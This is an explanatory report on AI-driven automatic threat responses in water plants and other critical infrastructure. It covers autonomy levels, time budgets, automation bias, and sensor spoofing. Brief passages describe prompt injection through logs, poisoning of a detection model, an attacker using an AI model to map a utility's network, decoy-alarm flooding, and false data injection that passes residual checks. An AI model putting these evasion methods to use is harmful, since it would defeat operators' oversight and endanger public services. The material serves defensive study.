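# The risks of letting AI trigger automatic threat responses in critical infrastructure

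## How an automatic threat response works

Critical infrastructure includes power, water, transport, communications, hospitals and other systems whose failure would harm public safety or essential services. These systems depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Information technology (IT) refers to the office systems that handle data. An automatic response is an action that a protective system takes on OT equipment or the network around it without a person approving that particular action. It might disconnect a computer from the network, restart a controller or shut down a process.

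Automatic protection has long been in use. A protective relay, for example, opens a breaker without human approval when the current runs too high. Operators are now starting to let trained AI models decide when to act, on evidence much less clear than one measured limit, partly because attackers have become faster. According to the security company Dragos, as reported in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), an attacker broke into the IT systems of a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico in January 2026, then used Anthropic's Claude model to explore the network and pick out an industrial gateway and a control platform. A defender who has to wake an engineer may respond too late to such an attack. But an automatic system that can stop a pump to defend a plant can also do so unnecessarily.

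### One case at a small water plant

Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, built a software replica of an industrial site with two water tanks, which can stand in for a small water plant. Each tank has a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps and valves. The PLC works in a loop. A sensor measures the water level, the PLC compares it with a target, and a pump or valve moves the level towards the target. Such loops repeat at intervals ranging from a few milliseconds to a few minutes.

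Three supervisory computers sit above the PLCs. Two run human-machine interfaces (HMIs), the screens on which operators watch the process and change its settings. The third is an engineering workstation, which can load new programs onto the PLCs. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the control-room software that gathers readings from many sites and sends commands back to them. The attacker in Le and Stadler's scenario starts in the office network, which lies beyond the supervisory computers.

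Some plants have another layer, a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. It brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from the ordinary controls, though some newer designs let the two communicate. These systems are typical of chemical, refinery and nuclear processes, so a small waterworks may well not have one.

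The response pipeline is the chain from sensor reading to AI decision to action. In the replica, it starts with a monitor on the network switch that produces six counts of data packets every 30 seconds. The counts cover traffic between parts of the network, between each supervisory computer and the office side, and between each PLC and the control room. They do not reveal an intruder directly, because engineers logging in and screens polling the PLCs also produce traffic.

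The model therefore turns the counts into probabilities. A supervisory computer can be in one of five states: undiscovered by the attacker, discovered, scanned, exploited, or inspected, which means that the attacker has learned how to control the PLCs from it. A tank process is either normal or corrupted. Le and Stadler gave each state a cost, and the simplest of their decision rules scores a machine by its expected cost:

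R = Σ b(s) × σ(s)

b(s) is the probability that the machine is in state s, and σ(s) is the cost of that state. A scanned computer costs 0.2, an exploited one 1.5, an inspected one 3.5 and a corrupted tank process 10. Resetting a computer costs 2 and resetting a tank process costs 3. These reset costs determine the score thresholds above which the rule acts.

Suppose the counts imply a 30% chance that the intruder has exploited the engineering workstation and a 50% chance that he has gone on to inspect it. The score is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 2.2. If the threshold equals the reset cost of 2, the rule resets the workstation. For a tank process, the score is 10 times the probability of corruption, and the rule restarts the process once that probability passes 30%. The rule can therefore interrupt a running process that is more than twice as likely to be sound as corrupted.

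A reset reboots the machine, renews its credentials and changes its network address. This disconnects the intruder, but also everyone else for a while. After a PLC reset, the control room cannot supervise that tank until the HMIs and the workstation have the new address. Isolating a computer, a common alternative, leaves it running but blocks its connections.

A plant could feed tank levels into a pipeline like Le and Stadler's, though their system does not read them. If a tank's level keeps rising while the reported flows imply it should fall, a model can score the mismatch, and the response might be to stop the inlet pump.

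### Why an interruption matters more in a plant

In an office, rebooting a suspicious laptop costs somebody twenty minutes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, explains in its 2023 guide to OT security why that habit does not carry over. Many industrial processes run continuously, operators often plan outages days or weeks ahead, and even momentary downtime may be unacceptable. IT security gives most weight to the confidentiality and integrity of data; in OT human safety comes first, then protection of the process. The guide's rule for defenders is blunt: "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." (NIST opened a revision of the guide with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) in January.)

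The damage can also spread to other infrastructure. NIST gives the example of a power company that loses the microwave link its SCADA system uses. Without monitoring and control, the company may have to take a large generating unit offline, which would cut power to a substation. The resulting imbalance could spread into a blackout that affects refineries, water treatment and pipelines. A defensive system could cut the microwave link by isolating the wrong network segment, just as an attacker could cut it deliberately.

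Stopping a pump at the water plant may lower pressure at the hydrants, or cause an overflow if that pump was emptying the tank. The result depends on the pump, the hour and the state of the other tank, none of which can be read from packet counts. The choice between letting a service run unprotected when its protection fails (fail open) and stopping it (fail closed) also depends on plant conditions that packet counts don't show. For this reason, experts who spoke to Alspach argued that OT staff should have a central part in deciding how their plants use AI.

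### Threats and decision-makers

In this field, a "threat" can be either an intruder in the network or a hazardous physical state, such as a tank about to overflow. An intruder shows up in traffic, logins and changed files, while a hazardous state shows up in levels, pressures and temperatures. An intruder can cause a hazardous state, but so can a stuck valve, and an intruder can stay in a network for months while the plant runs normally. Confusing the two leads to the wrong response, such as isolating a workstation when a valve is stuck or stopping a pump to remove an intruder.

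Fixed rules, a trained model or a language-model agent may decide on the response. Fixed rules are conditions that a person wrote in advance. Safety instrumented systems use them, and NIST's guide describes a rail control system that uses them to stop a train before it enters a flooded section. In early research on automatic response to intruders, experts also wrote rules for which firewall settings should change after which alarm. An engineer can read a rule and work out what it will do, but the rule covers only the situations its author thought of.

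Trained detectors and policies learn from data. A detector learns what normal traffic looks like and scores departures from it, while a policy learns which action to take. Le and Stadler trained their policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions many times in simulation and adjusts towards those with a lower total penalty. Their best version keeps 500 running guesses about the state of the network and updates them every 30 seconds. It consistently outperformed the threshold rule in simulation, probably because the rule weighs a reset against the penalty for a single interval, while the policy learned over 100 intervals and could take into account what an intruder would do next.

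Language-model agents read text, such as alerts, logs and manuals, and can use software tools to carry out their proposals. They can handle situations that nobody trained them for and explain their proposals in plain words. But they sometimes make false statements fluently, and an attacker may plant instructions in the text they read, which is called prompt injection. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner bodies judged in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

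### From advice to action alone

Any of these decision-makers can have more or less authority. Most arrangements fit one of four degrees, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens when nobody answers.

| Degree of autonomy | What the system does about the suspect workstation | If no person reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Reports the evidence and perhaps suggests a reset | Nothing happens |
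| Approval | Prepares the reset and waits for a person to confirm it | Nothing happens |
| Veto | Announces the reset and carries it out after a delay unless a person stops it | The reset goes ahead |
| Action alone | Resets the workstation and reports it afterwards | The reset has already happened |

The most important distinction is between systems that need a person's approval to act and systems that act unless a person vetoes the action. A veto nominally gives people control, but when one operator is on shift at three in the morning, it may do no more than briefly delay the action. Under the definition above, systems that allow a veto and systems that act alone both respond automatically, since no person approves the particular action.

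One plant can also use several degrees of automation at once. An operator might let the system block an unknown laptop without approval, require approval before it isolates the engineering workstation, and accept only advice about the pumps.

### From early designs to current products

A NATO research group that worked from 2016 to 2019 developed in detail the idea of a software agent that defends a network by itself. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) divided such an agent into five functions: sensing the state of its surroundings, planning and choosing an action, carrying out the action and checking its effects, collaborating with other agents, and learning. Kott, Théron and colleagues knew of no existing agent with these capabilities.

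Their case for autonomy assumed a battlefield, where an enemy may jam communications and a vehicle's crew has neither the skill nor the time to fight malware. The design lets a remote controller observe, direct and modify the agent, but they expected that link to be down much of the time. They also accepted that the agent might "break" a friendly computer, and weighed that risk against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. A water utility can borrow the architecture, but the argument for autonomy is weaker there because its engineers can usually be reached by phone and the computer the agent breaks may be the one running the pumps.

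Companies now sell parts of this. The British security company Darktrace offers a product for OT networks that learns each site's normal behaviour and cuts off activity that departs from it. Cox-Robinson (2024), a product director at the company, writes in *Three Ways AI Secures OT & ICS from Cyber Attacks* that customers can set its response for single devices, types of device or whole subnets, and can run it "completely autonomously or in human confirmation mode". Darktrace's general product page lists the available actions, from mild to severe: block one kind of connection, hold a device to its normal behaviour, block all its traffic, or quarantine it. These actions are taken on the network, but blocking a PLC's traffic can affect the process it runs. The company adds that many organisations start with human confirmation and switch to full autonomy within weeks, but this covers all its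 customers, including offices, so it is weak evidence about how quickly a water plant should make that switch.

Darktrace's own case histories show why speed is attractive. *Stopped in its tracks* describes ransomware that had begun to encrypt shared files. One second after detection, the product blocked the unusual connections for five minutes, and it then quarantined the infected device. Four files were lost. *To be xor not to be* describes an early-morning infection attempt at a customer that had left the product in human confirmation mode. The company says automatic action would have prevented it entirely. Darktrace chose which cases to publish, and neither shows a plant operator how often the product blocks something harmless.

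Language models have mostly been introduced as advisers. Dragos launched an assistant called EmberAI in June 2026 that answers analysts' questions about OT equipment, weaknesses and network activity, and leaves the final decision to them, according to SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026). But assistants are starting to take actions themselves. In November 2026 Darktrace released a connector that lets a customer's AI assistant search security data and carry out some actions, including changes to the list of trusted internet domains. The connector has a read-only mode, and the company advises customers to keep human oversight of actions that could cause disruption.

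It is hard to say how many plants let AI act automatically. Nozomi Networks reported in *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) that 87.7% of respondents to a survey sponsored by two security vendors were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT security, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one function. Neither figure counts the sites where AI may act without approval.

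Research systems attempt more than these products do, but under easier conditions. Le and Stadler tested their policy only on the replica, in 20 runs against each of three attacker strategies. It performed nearly as well as an idealised defender that could observe everything the attacker did. A full model of how traffic depends on the state of the network would have needed around 100 million intervals of traffic data. They had recorded only 40,000, about 14 days' worth, so they fitted a simpler model. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the policy's guesses also depend on a description of how the attacker behaves. Defenders will not be given this description in a real attack. Most important for a plant, Le and Stadler left operational safety to future work. Only the penalty they assigned to restarts discourages their policy from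 restarting a tank.

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, ran trained agents in a virtual computer network with an automated attacker and simulated users, and measured the disruption each defence caused. The trained agents defended the network more efficiently overall than fixed heuristics and came closest to human operators. This is encouraging for network defence, but the test did not include industrial equipment such as pumps. A proposal of October 2026, *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, has a more cautious design. A learned policy adjusts monitoring, access and network segmentation within safety constraints, with operator approval and a way to undo changes, and it never commands the industrial process itself.

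### How the response itself does harm

A wrong action is a response that does harm because there was no threat, because it did not fit the threat, or because an attacker provoked it. At the water plant, it can begin with false input. A level sensor that is faulty or controlled by an attacker can report a half-empty tank as nearly full. The model scores that reading correctly and stops the inlet pump, and the tank runs dry. An attacker who controls the sensor can therefore empty the tank without access to the pump.

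The model may also be at fault. Someone who can alter its training data, weights or updates can make it treat an engineer's routine login as an intrusion. If it is a language model, an instruction planted in a log file may be enough. The threshold can also be wrong, even when the sensors and the model work as intended. The rule that restarts a tank process at a 30% chance of corruption will restart many healthy processes if real attacks are rare.

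The opposite error is a missed threat, where the pipeline does not respond to a real attack. It has the same three causes: a falsified level that looks normal, a model trained to ignore one attacker's traffic, or a threshold set too high. For a given model and data, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, so somebody has to decide how bad each one is. Le and Stadler assigned a penalty of 3 to restarting a tank process and 10 to every 30 seconds that a process was corrupted. In a real plant this ratio is not fixed, because a needless restart does little harm when the tanks are full and much more during a fire.

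## Choosing between automatic action and human approval

One plant can combine several degrees of autonomy, so the practical approach is to list every response the pipeline could carry out and choose a degree for each. The choice depends mainly on how much harm the response would do if there were no threat, how hard it would be to reverse, and how much time a real threat would leave for a decision.

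### An inventory of responses

A first rating for the small water plant with two tanks might look like this. Its engineers would replace the rough time estimates with their own.

| Response | Harm if there was no threat | How hard to reverse | Time a real threat leaves | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an alert | Takes an operator's attention | Nothing to reverse | Any | Automatic |
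| Block one connection | Small for an office link, large if it carries commands to a PLC | Seconds, once somebody notices | Minutes | Automatic for listed connections |
| Isolate a computer | Small for a visitor's laptop, loss of the operator's view if it is the only HMI | Minutes | Minutes | Automatic for unknown devices, approval for HMIs |
| Reset a controller | The control room loses sight of a tank | Minutes, but the level will have moved | Seconds to minutes | Approval |
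| Open a breaker | Every pump behind it stops | Seconds for the breaker, longer for the pumps | Milliseconds for an electrical fault, minutes for an intruder | Protective relay for faults, approval for the AI |
| Shut down the plant | Low pressure, then no water | Hours to days | Seconds if a tank is about to overflow, hours on a mere suspicion | Fixed rule at a measured limit, otherwise a person |

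An inventory entry such as "isolate a computer" is too vague, because the harm depends on which computer. Each entry should name its target and, where it matters, the state of the plant. For example, "stop the inlet pump while tank 2 is below half" needs a different rating from "stop the inlet pump". Reversing a command also may not reverse its effect. An operator can close a breaker in a second, but the pumps behind it have to restart in order, and closing the breaker doesn't undo an overflow that has already happened.

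An AI system that only alerts operators can still contribute to a needless shutdown. CISA and its partner agencies warn that alarm errors from AI can distract operators, add to their mental load, and lead to further human error and unnecessary downtime.

Medairy and Turner (2026), in *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight*, an article in the magazine of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, propose a simpler system of three tiers. In the first, software quarantines a suspicious file without approval. In the second, one person must confirm before the software revokes a login. In the third, people make the high-risk decisions, following a script written in advance for stated conditions. The pattern is useful, but the examples come from office security. At a plant, the suspicious file may be part of the HMI software, and the login may belong to the only operator on shift, so engineers who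 know the process have to decide which tier each action belongs in.

### How a command can go wrong

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for finding out how a control command can cause harm even when no component has broken. It suits AI because an AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out.

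The method has four steps. The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent, such as a flooded pump house or fire crews without water, and the hazards that can lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system, such as a tank filled above its maximum level, a tank with too little water to maintain pressure, or a control room with no data from either tank.

The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who can command what and what information comes back. At the water plant, the pipeline commands the pump, the pump changes the level, and a sensor reports the level to the PLC, the pipeline and the operator's screen. The drawing can reveal that the operator and the pipeline rely on the same sensor, which would leave the operator no independent way to check a proposed action.

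The analyst then takes each command and asks what happens if it is absent, unneeded, mistimed, or stopped too soon or applied too long. For "stop the inlet pump", the answers might be:

| How the command goes wrong | Effect at the water plant | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Absent when needed | The tank overflows | A separate level switch stops the pump whatever the AI decides |
| Given when not needed | The tank drains and pressure falls | A second measurement must agree first |
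| Too early, too late or out of order | The pump stops before tank 2 is ready to take over | The pipeline checks tank 2 before it acts |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The pump restarts while the attacker still holds the valve, or stays off all night | A person must review the stop within 20 minutes |

The last step is to work out why the pipeline would give such a command. Barrett and colleagues look for causes in the controller's decision rule, its model of the process, the sensors, the actuators, the process itself and the delays between them. Delays are easy to overlook. Le and Stadler's monitor, for example, delivers packet counts every 30 seconds, so a pipeline built on it could react to a situation that ended half a minute earlier.

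The most useful comparison for choosing between automatic action and human approval is between the first two rows of the table. If failing to issue a command quickly does severe harm and issuing it needlessly does little, the command is a good candidate for automation. For example, an intruder left on the engineering workstation could load new programs onto the PLCs, while isolating the workstation needlessly has little immediate effect, since the PLCs run without it. The exception is maintenance, when isolation might interrupt an engineer halfway through loading a program. A plant could reasonably require approval during maintenance and allow automatic isolation at other times.

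STPA lists ways a system can fail but does not estimate how often each will happen. Barrett and colleagues also restrict their framework to a simple controller and process, and largely leave systems in which a person and an AI share control to future work. Human approval creates such a system, so an analyst should include the operator in the diagram and ask the same four questions about the approval itself.

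### The time budget

Approval is only useful if it arrives in time. The condition is:

time to detect + time to approve + time to act < time to damage

For a filling tank, the time to damage is the remaining height divided by the rate of rise. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, give an example from a water treatment test bed with real controllers and a simulated process. The water is normally at level 80, the alarm sounds at 90, and the tank overflows above 100. An attacker fully opens the inlet and stops the drainage just before the alarm, so the level rises by about 1.5 units a second. The inlet valve takes three seconds to close.

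When the alarm sounds, the tank has 10 units of room left, which the water fills in 6.7 seconds at 1.5 units per second. The valve needs three of those seconds, leaving 3.7 for everything else. But the controller checks for alarms only at intervals, and the level has reached 96 by the time recovery starts. If the level rose at the same rate throughout, that delay lasted four seconds. The remaining 4 units fill in 2.7 seconds, before the valve can finish, so the level reaches about 100.5 and the tank overflows.

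This failure occurred without any human delay. If an operator needed a minute to read the alarm and confirm the action, the level would rise by 63 × 1.5 = 94.5 units during that minute and the three seconds the valve needs. The alarm would then have to sound at level 5.5, when the tank is almost empty, so human approval is unworkable against this attack at any sensible alarm setting.

In ordinary operation, a stuck valve at the same plant might raise the level by 0.05 units a second, leaving the operator 200 seconds after the alarm to decide. An attacker may be able to cause a far faster change than any in the plant's records, so the budget should use the fastest change an attacker could cause. Engineers can reduce that maximum by restricting the inlet pipe. Holding the rise to 0.1 units a second would leave 100 seconds after the alarm, enough for the one-minute approval.

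Having little time to respond is a reason to automate the action, but not necessarily to let AI make the decision. A level switch that closes the inlet at a fixed height also acts without approval, and an engineer can predict what it will do. CISA advises operators to consider whether an established technology meets the need before they turn to AI.

Abbas and colleagues then counted how often detection comes too late. They call a state "too late to recover" if starting the plant's existing recovery procedure at the moment of detection can no longer bring the process back safely. Their program searched for attacks that lead to such states on a miniature factory, a chemical process and a water plant, all of them test beds. Of 517 attack scenarios, 392 (76%) were already unrecoverable at detection. In those scenarios, the median time left was 5 seconds for the factory, 18 for the chemical process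 and 7 for the water plant.

The 76% is not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed, because the program was looking for this outcome. Two other attack generators, which did not look for it, produced unrecoverable states in 7% and 8% of their scenarios. The simulated attackers also understood the process well and could write values to the controllers. The timing matters more for the choice of autonomy. Software carried out the recovery in these tests, with no wait for approval, so adding a person to the same procedure would have made it slower. (The tests did not allow for an experienced operator who improvises something better.)

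Faster action would not have rescued all 392 cases either. In 222 of them, the recovery could not be completed in time, but in the other 170, the recovery caused a new danger. At the chemical plant, the standard response to an overheating reactor is to increase cooling and vent gas to a scrubber, which neutralises it. The attacker had already strained the process so much that continued venting risked releasing toxic gas. An automatic system that carried out the standard response would have caused this harm sooner.

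Abbas and colleagues reduced the unrecoverable cases from 392 to 111 by moving the alarms earlier, limiting how fast equipment could change, and adding more gradual recovery steps. By comparison, two published attack detectors added to the original set-up raised the alarm early enough in only 28% and 20% of the cases. However, earlier alarms can mean more false alarms.

None of the three test beds had a safety instrumented system, but a real fertiliser plant, studied in simulation, had boiler protection. In the simulation, the attacker slowly raised the burner's output and then began to close the feedwater valve. The alarm and recovery worked as designed but came too late, and the boiler tripped. The separate boiler protection prevented physical damage but caused an unplanned shutdown. The plant's engineers confirmed the problem and changed their guidance to call for earlier intervention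 and a check that valves respond.

The plant can decide many cases using the time budget and the STPA answers. If the budget leaves time for approval and a wrong action would be harmful, a person should approve the action. If there isn't time and the action is easy to reverse, the pipeline can act alone. The hard cases are urgent actions that would be harmful if wrong, such as closing the inlet during a fire. For these, the plant should look for a smaller action, a fixed rule, or a physical change that slows the process down before it gives the decision to an AI.

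### The case for speed

Operators usually have more time to respond to a network intruder than to a filling tank, but that time is shrinking. In tests published in October 2026, Booz Allen let AI models attack an isolated OT laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromise at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Although they had not seen the systems before, they found other routes when blocked and moved physical equipment.

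Medairy and Turner compare how long an attack takes with how long approval takes. In research for one of the firm's products, a traditional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval. The automated attacker needed six minutes to take over the whole domain, the system that controls accounts and access across an office network. Medairy and Turner also cite a study of attacks in which intruders took 34 minutes to move from the first machine to another, and four minutes in the fastest case.

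Booz Allen has a commercial reason to publish tests in which people are too slow, because it sells automatic response. Its *Build a Holistic OT Cybersecurity Strategy in 4 Steps* offers operators an AI-driven detection service that can "carry out tailored response actions". The 16-minute figure may still be right, and other evidence in this field also points to faster attacks, but a test in a laboratory the company chose cannot show how long an attack on a particular water plant would take.

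A plant may also be able to respond in time without full automation. Suppose a monitor detects the intruder after five minutes, blocking his connection takes one minute, and he needs 16 minutes to reach the control network. That leaves ten minutes for a decision. A 45-minute chain of approvals would take far too long, but an operator on shift with authority to block the connection could act in time. A plant that cannot approve such a block within ten minutes may have too many people in the chain. When nobody is on site at night, automatic blocking may be the only option that works.

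Medairy and Turner want people to decide during planning which conditions justify which action. They concede that speed is valuable only if detection is accurate, and that most organisations' detection is not yet reliable enough. In their firm's survey of more than 100 US federal technology and security officials, only 36% thought AI defences could keep pace with AI attacks, and half were unsure.

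AI can also save time before an attack, without any authority to act during one. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States (PNNL, 2026) describes a system called ALOHA that adapts known attacks to a site's own equipment, replays them and suggests protections. In a simulated water treatment plant, preparing a defence against an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours with ALOHA. Reconstructing such an attack would typically take weeks on its own. A person can review the suggested changes before anyone installs them, so operators don't have to choose between speed and approval.

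### The case for people

The most direct official advice is the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, nine agencies from seven countries in total. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT without a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decision. The agencies are concerned that when an AI system influences the controls directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes control logic, they recommend points at which a person steps in, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor.

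The agencies give latency as another reason for the limit. Although a computer is faster than a person, an AI system may still fail to meet the strict timing of a control loop, especially if the data has to travel to a cloud service and back. For the fastest actions, both the person and the AI may be too slow, and a relay or a fixed rule in the PLC remains the better choice.

The agencies are even stricter about language models, which they say almost certainly should not make safety decisions. Combined with the inventory above, this rules out a language model that stops pumps or resets PLCs on its own judgement. It does not clearly rule out one that blocks an office laptop, although blocking the laptop becomes a safety decision if it turns out to be the operator's only way to monitor a tank.

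The guidance is voluntary. Because it covers every use of AI in OT, from maintenance forecasts to control, it doesn't list permitted responses or set a time limit for approvals. Its main argument for involving people is that operators supply context. For example, an operator may know that strange traffic comes from a contractor who is working on tank 2 that day. Regular involvement also maintains the manual skills that staff will need when the AI is unavailable.

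Most industrial practice is still cautious. According to the IEEE Computer Society, a professional association for computing, most AI agents in industry only monitor equipment and flag anomalies for people to review. The consultancy Gartner forecast in February 2026 that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, but did not explain in its announcement how it reached that prediction.

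### How good is human approval?

Human approval protects a plant only if the person can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking the evidence oneself, makes this harder. It leads people to miss problems that the computer does not report and to follow recommendations that other evidence contradicts.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. Those students noticed 59% of the events the aid failed to report, compared with 97% for students without it. Students with the aid also often followed its wrong advice, even though the gauges contradicted it.

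Professional training does not remove the problem. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, gave airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots shut the engine down even though its other indicators were normal. An approval step at a plant has to prevent similar needless shutdowns, which operators could avoid by checking the other instruments. Both experiments are old and took place in simulated aircraft, so their error rates will not carry over to a control room, but they do show why a confirmation button is weak evidence of oversight.

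An approval screen that shows only "Intrusion detected, 94% confidence. Reset PLC 1?" gives the operator nothing to check. It could also show the tank level from a second sensor, the maintenance schedule and the likely effect of the reset. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses. The time budget should include the minutes these checks take, because approval offers little more protection than automatic action if the operator has to click at once.

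An attacker can also distract operators from a real attack by flooding them with decoy alarms. In an example from *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021), the attacker repeatedly tries to log in to a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The login alarms keep the operators busy, and they fail to respond to the temperature in time. Decoy attacks are easy to launch because they only have to set off an alarm, not succeed.

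An operator who spends five minutes on each request can review 12 an hour. If an attacker triggers 60 requests an hour that all look alike, and only one responds to a real threat, the operator reaches one in five, so the real one has a 20% chance of a proper review within the hour. Reviewing all 60 would leave one minute for each, which makes automation bias more likely.

The pipeline's degree of autonomy determines what happens to the other 48 requests. If it needs approval, none of the proposed actions goes ahead, including any response to the real threat that may be among them. If it acts unless somebody vetoes the action, all 48 go ahead, and the attacker has used the decoys to make the plant isolate its own machines. A plant should therefore decide in advance what happens when requests arrive faster than people can review them, and should not let disruptive actions go ahead just because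 nobody vetoed them in time.

Huang and Zhu proposed software that learns which alarms to make less noticeable so that operators can finish inspecting the rest. It reduced the risk by up to 20% in their simulations, but they modelled the operators mathematically and did not test the software on people. The software could also play down an alarm about a real threat. Grouping repeated login failures into a single request would be a smaller change with less to go wrong.

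### Colonial Pipeline and the cost of caution

People can also order a shutdown that does more damage than the intruder. Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's IT network. According to later US Senate testimony by the company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, a control room supervisor then ordered a halt, and staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10.

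The company shut down the pipeline to keep the malware from spreading to the OT network, if it had not done so already. Investigators later found no sign that it had. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and began restarting the pipeline on 12 May, but deliveries took several more days to return to normal. Thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

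The decision was defensible, because at 5:55 nobody knew how far the attackers had got, and losing control of a fuel pipeline could have been much worse than closing it. But the case shows that having a human decide does not rule out a damaging overreaction. It also shows that a shutdown can take much longer to reverse than to carry out. Stopping the pipeline took 15 minutes, and it stayed out of service for five days. An automatic system with the same authority could have saved about an hour at the start, but the company would have faced the same restart.

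In 2022, the US pipeline safety regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million against Colonial, alleging that inadequate planning for manual shutdown and restart had contributed to the disruption. A water plant can prepare for the same situation by adding a smaller response to its inventory, such as cutting the link between the office and control networks, and by practising running the tanks by hand while that link is down.

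## Checking whether the sensors can be trusted

The time budget and the approval screen both depend on accurate sensor readings. A spoofed sensor is a sensor or data feed that an attacker has caused to report false values. The attacker may want to hide a real threat, for example by showing a normal level while a tank overflows, or to fake one so that the plant's own defence stops a working pump.

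Faking a threat is usually easier than hiding one. To hide an overflow, for example, an attacker must also cause it, which takes access to a pump or valve, and must keep the sensor reading false until the water spills. An attacker faking an overflow needs to control only the sensor, and just until the automatic response has acted. A shutdown can take days to reverse, as it did at Colonial Pipeline, so a brief false reading can cause a long outage.

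An attacker may want to hide a real threat or trigger a false response, and a defence against one can make the other easier. If a plant stops its inlet pump when any one of three level sensors reads high, an attacker has to spoof all three to hide a high level but only one to stop the pump. Each check therefore needs to be assessed against both aims.

### The residual test

Power companies have long compared their meters with one another to find bad readings. A control centre cannot measure every quantity it needs, so software estimates the state of the grid from the meters it has. There are normally more meters than unknown quantities, so the readings overlap and a false one should disagree with the rest. The usual model is:

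z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings and x is the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid's state. H is a table of numbers that converts any state into the readings it should produce, and e is the meters' error. The software finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the list of gaps between the actual readings and those the fitted state would produce. The software squares these gaps, adds them up and takes the square root to get the residual norm. It raises an alarm if the norm exceeds a threshold τ.

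Suppose the water plant has three equally accurate level meters on one tank, and the pipeline stops the inlet pump when the estimated level passes 110. The level is the only unknown, and each meter should read it, so H is a column of three ones and the best fit is the average of the three readings.

| Readings | Estimated level | Residual norm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 101, 99 | 100 | 1.4 | Passes the test, pump runs |
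| 120, 101, 99 (20 added to the first) | 106.7 | 16.4 | Alarm |
| 120, 121, 119 (20 added to all three) | 120 | 1.4 | Passes the test, pump stops |

In the top row, the gaps are 0, 1 and −1, so the norm is √2, or about 1.4. Adding 20 to one meter changes the gaps to 13.3, −5.7 and −7.7 and raises the norm to 16.4. Adding 20 to all three meters also raises the average by 20, so the gaps stay the same. The test doesn't detect the change, even though the estimate is now past the trip limit.

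If each meter is typically off by one unit and the plant accepts a false alarm on 5% of checks, the standard statistical calculation for three meters and one unknown gives a threshold τ of about 2.4. With the readings above, an attacker could add 2.4 to the first meter without raising an alarm, but this would move the estimate by only 0.8. The test limits how far an attacker who controls one meter can shift the estimate, but it fails if he controls all three.

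### False data that fits the model

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same thing can happen in any system that uses this test. The attacker chooses the error c that he wants in the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

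The added terms cancel, so if the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is. In the tank example, c is 20 and Hc is 20 for each of the three meters.

An attacker who controls only some of the meters needs a combination that requires no change at the others. No such combination exists for the tank, because the level affects all three meters. In a large grid, most quantities affect only nearby meters, so an attacker is more likely to find one. Liu and colleagues tested the idea on simulated grids with up to 300 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. In the largest grid, controlling 10 of the 1,122 meters was enough in most cases to falsify one chosen quantity by a chosen amount.

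The attack is still hard to carry out. In the journal version of the same work, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) note that the attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only in the control centre. The attacker must also alter meters, often in protected substations, or change their data in transit. The proof itself uses a simplified, linear model of power flow, which is less accurate for large grids.

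Newer work has weakened the first of these protections. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) used the full nonlinear equations and assumed an attacker who does not know the grid's parameters. The attacker has only past readings and the general form of the power equations, which is in textbooks. A neural network trained on this material learned which sets of readings are physically possible, and then produced false sets that were also physically possible.

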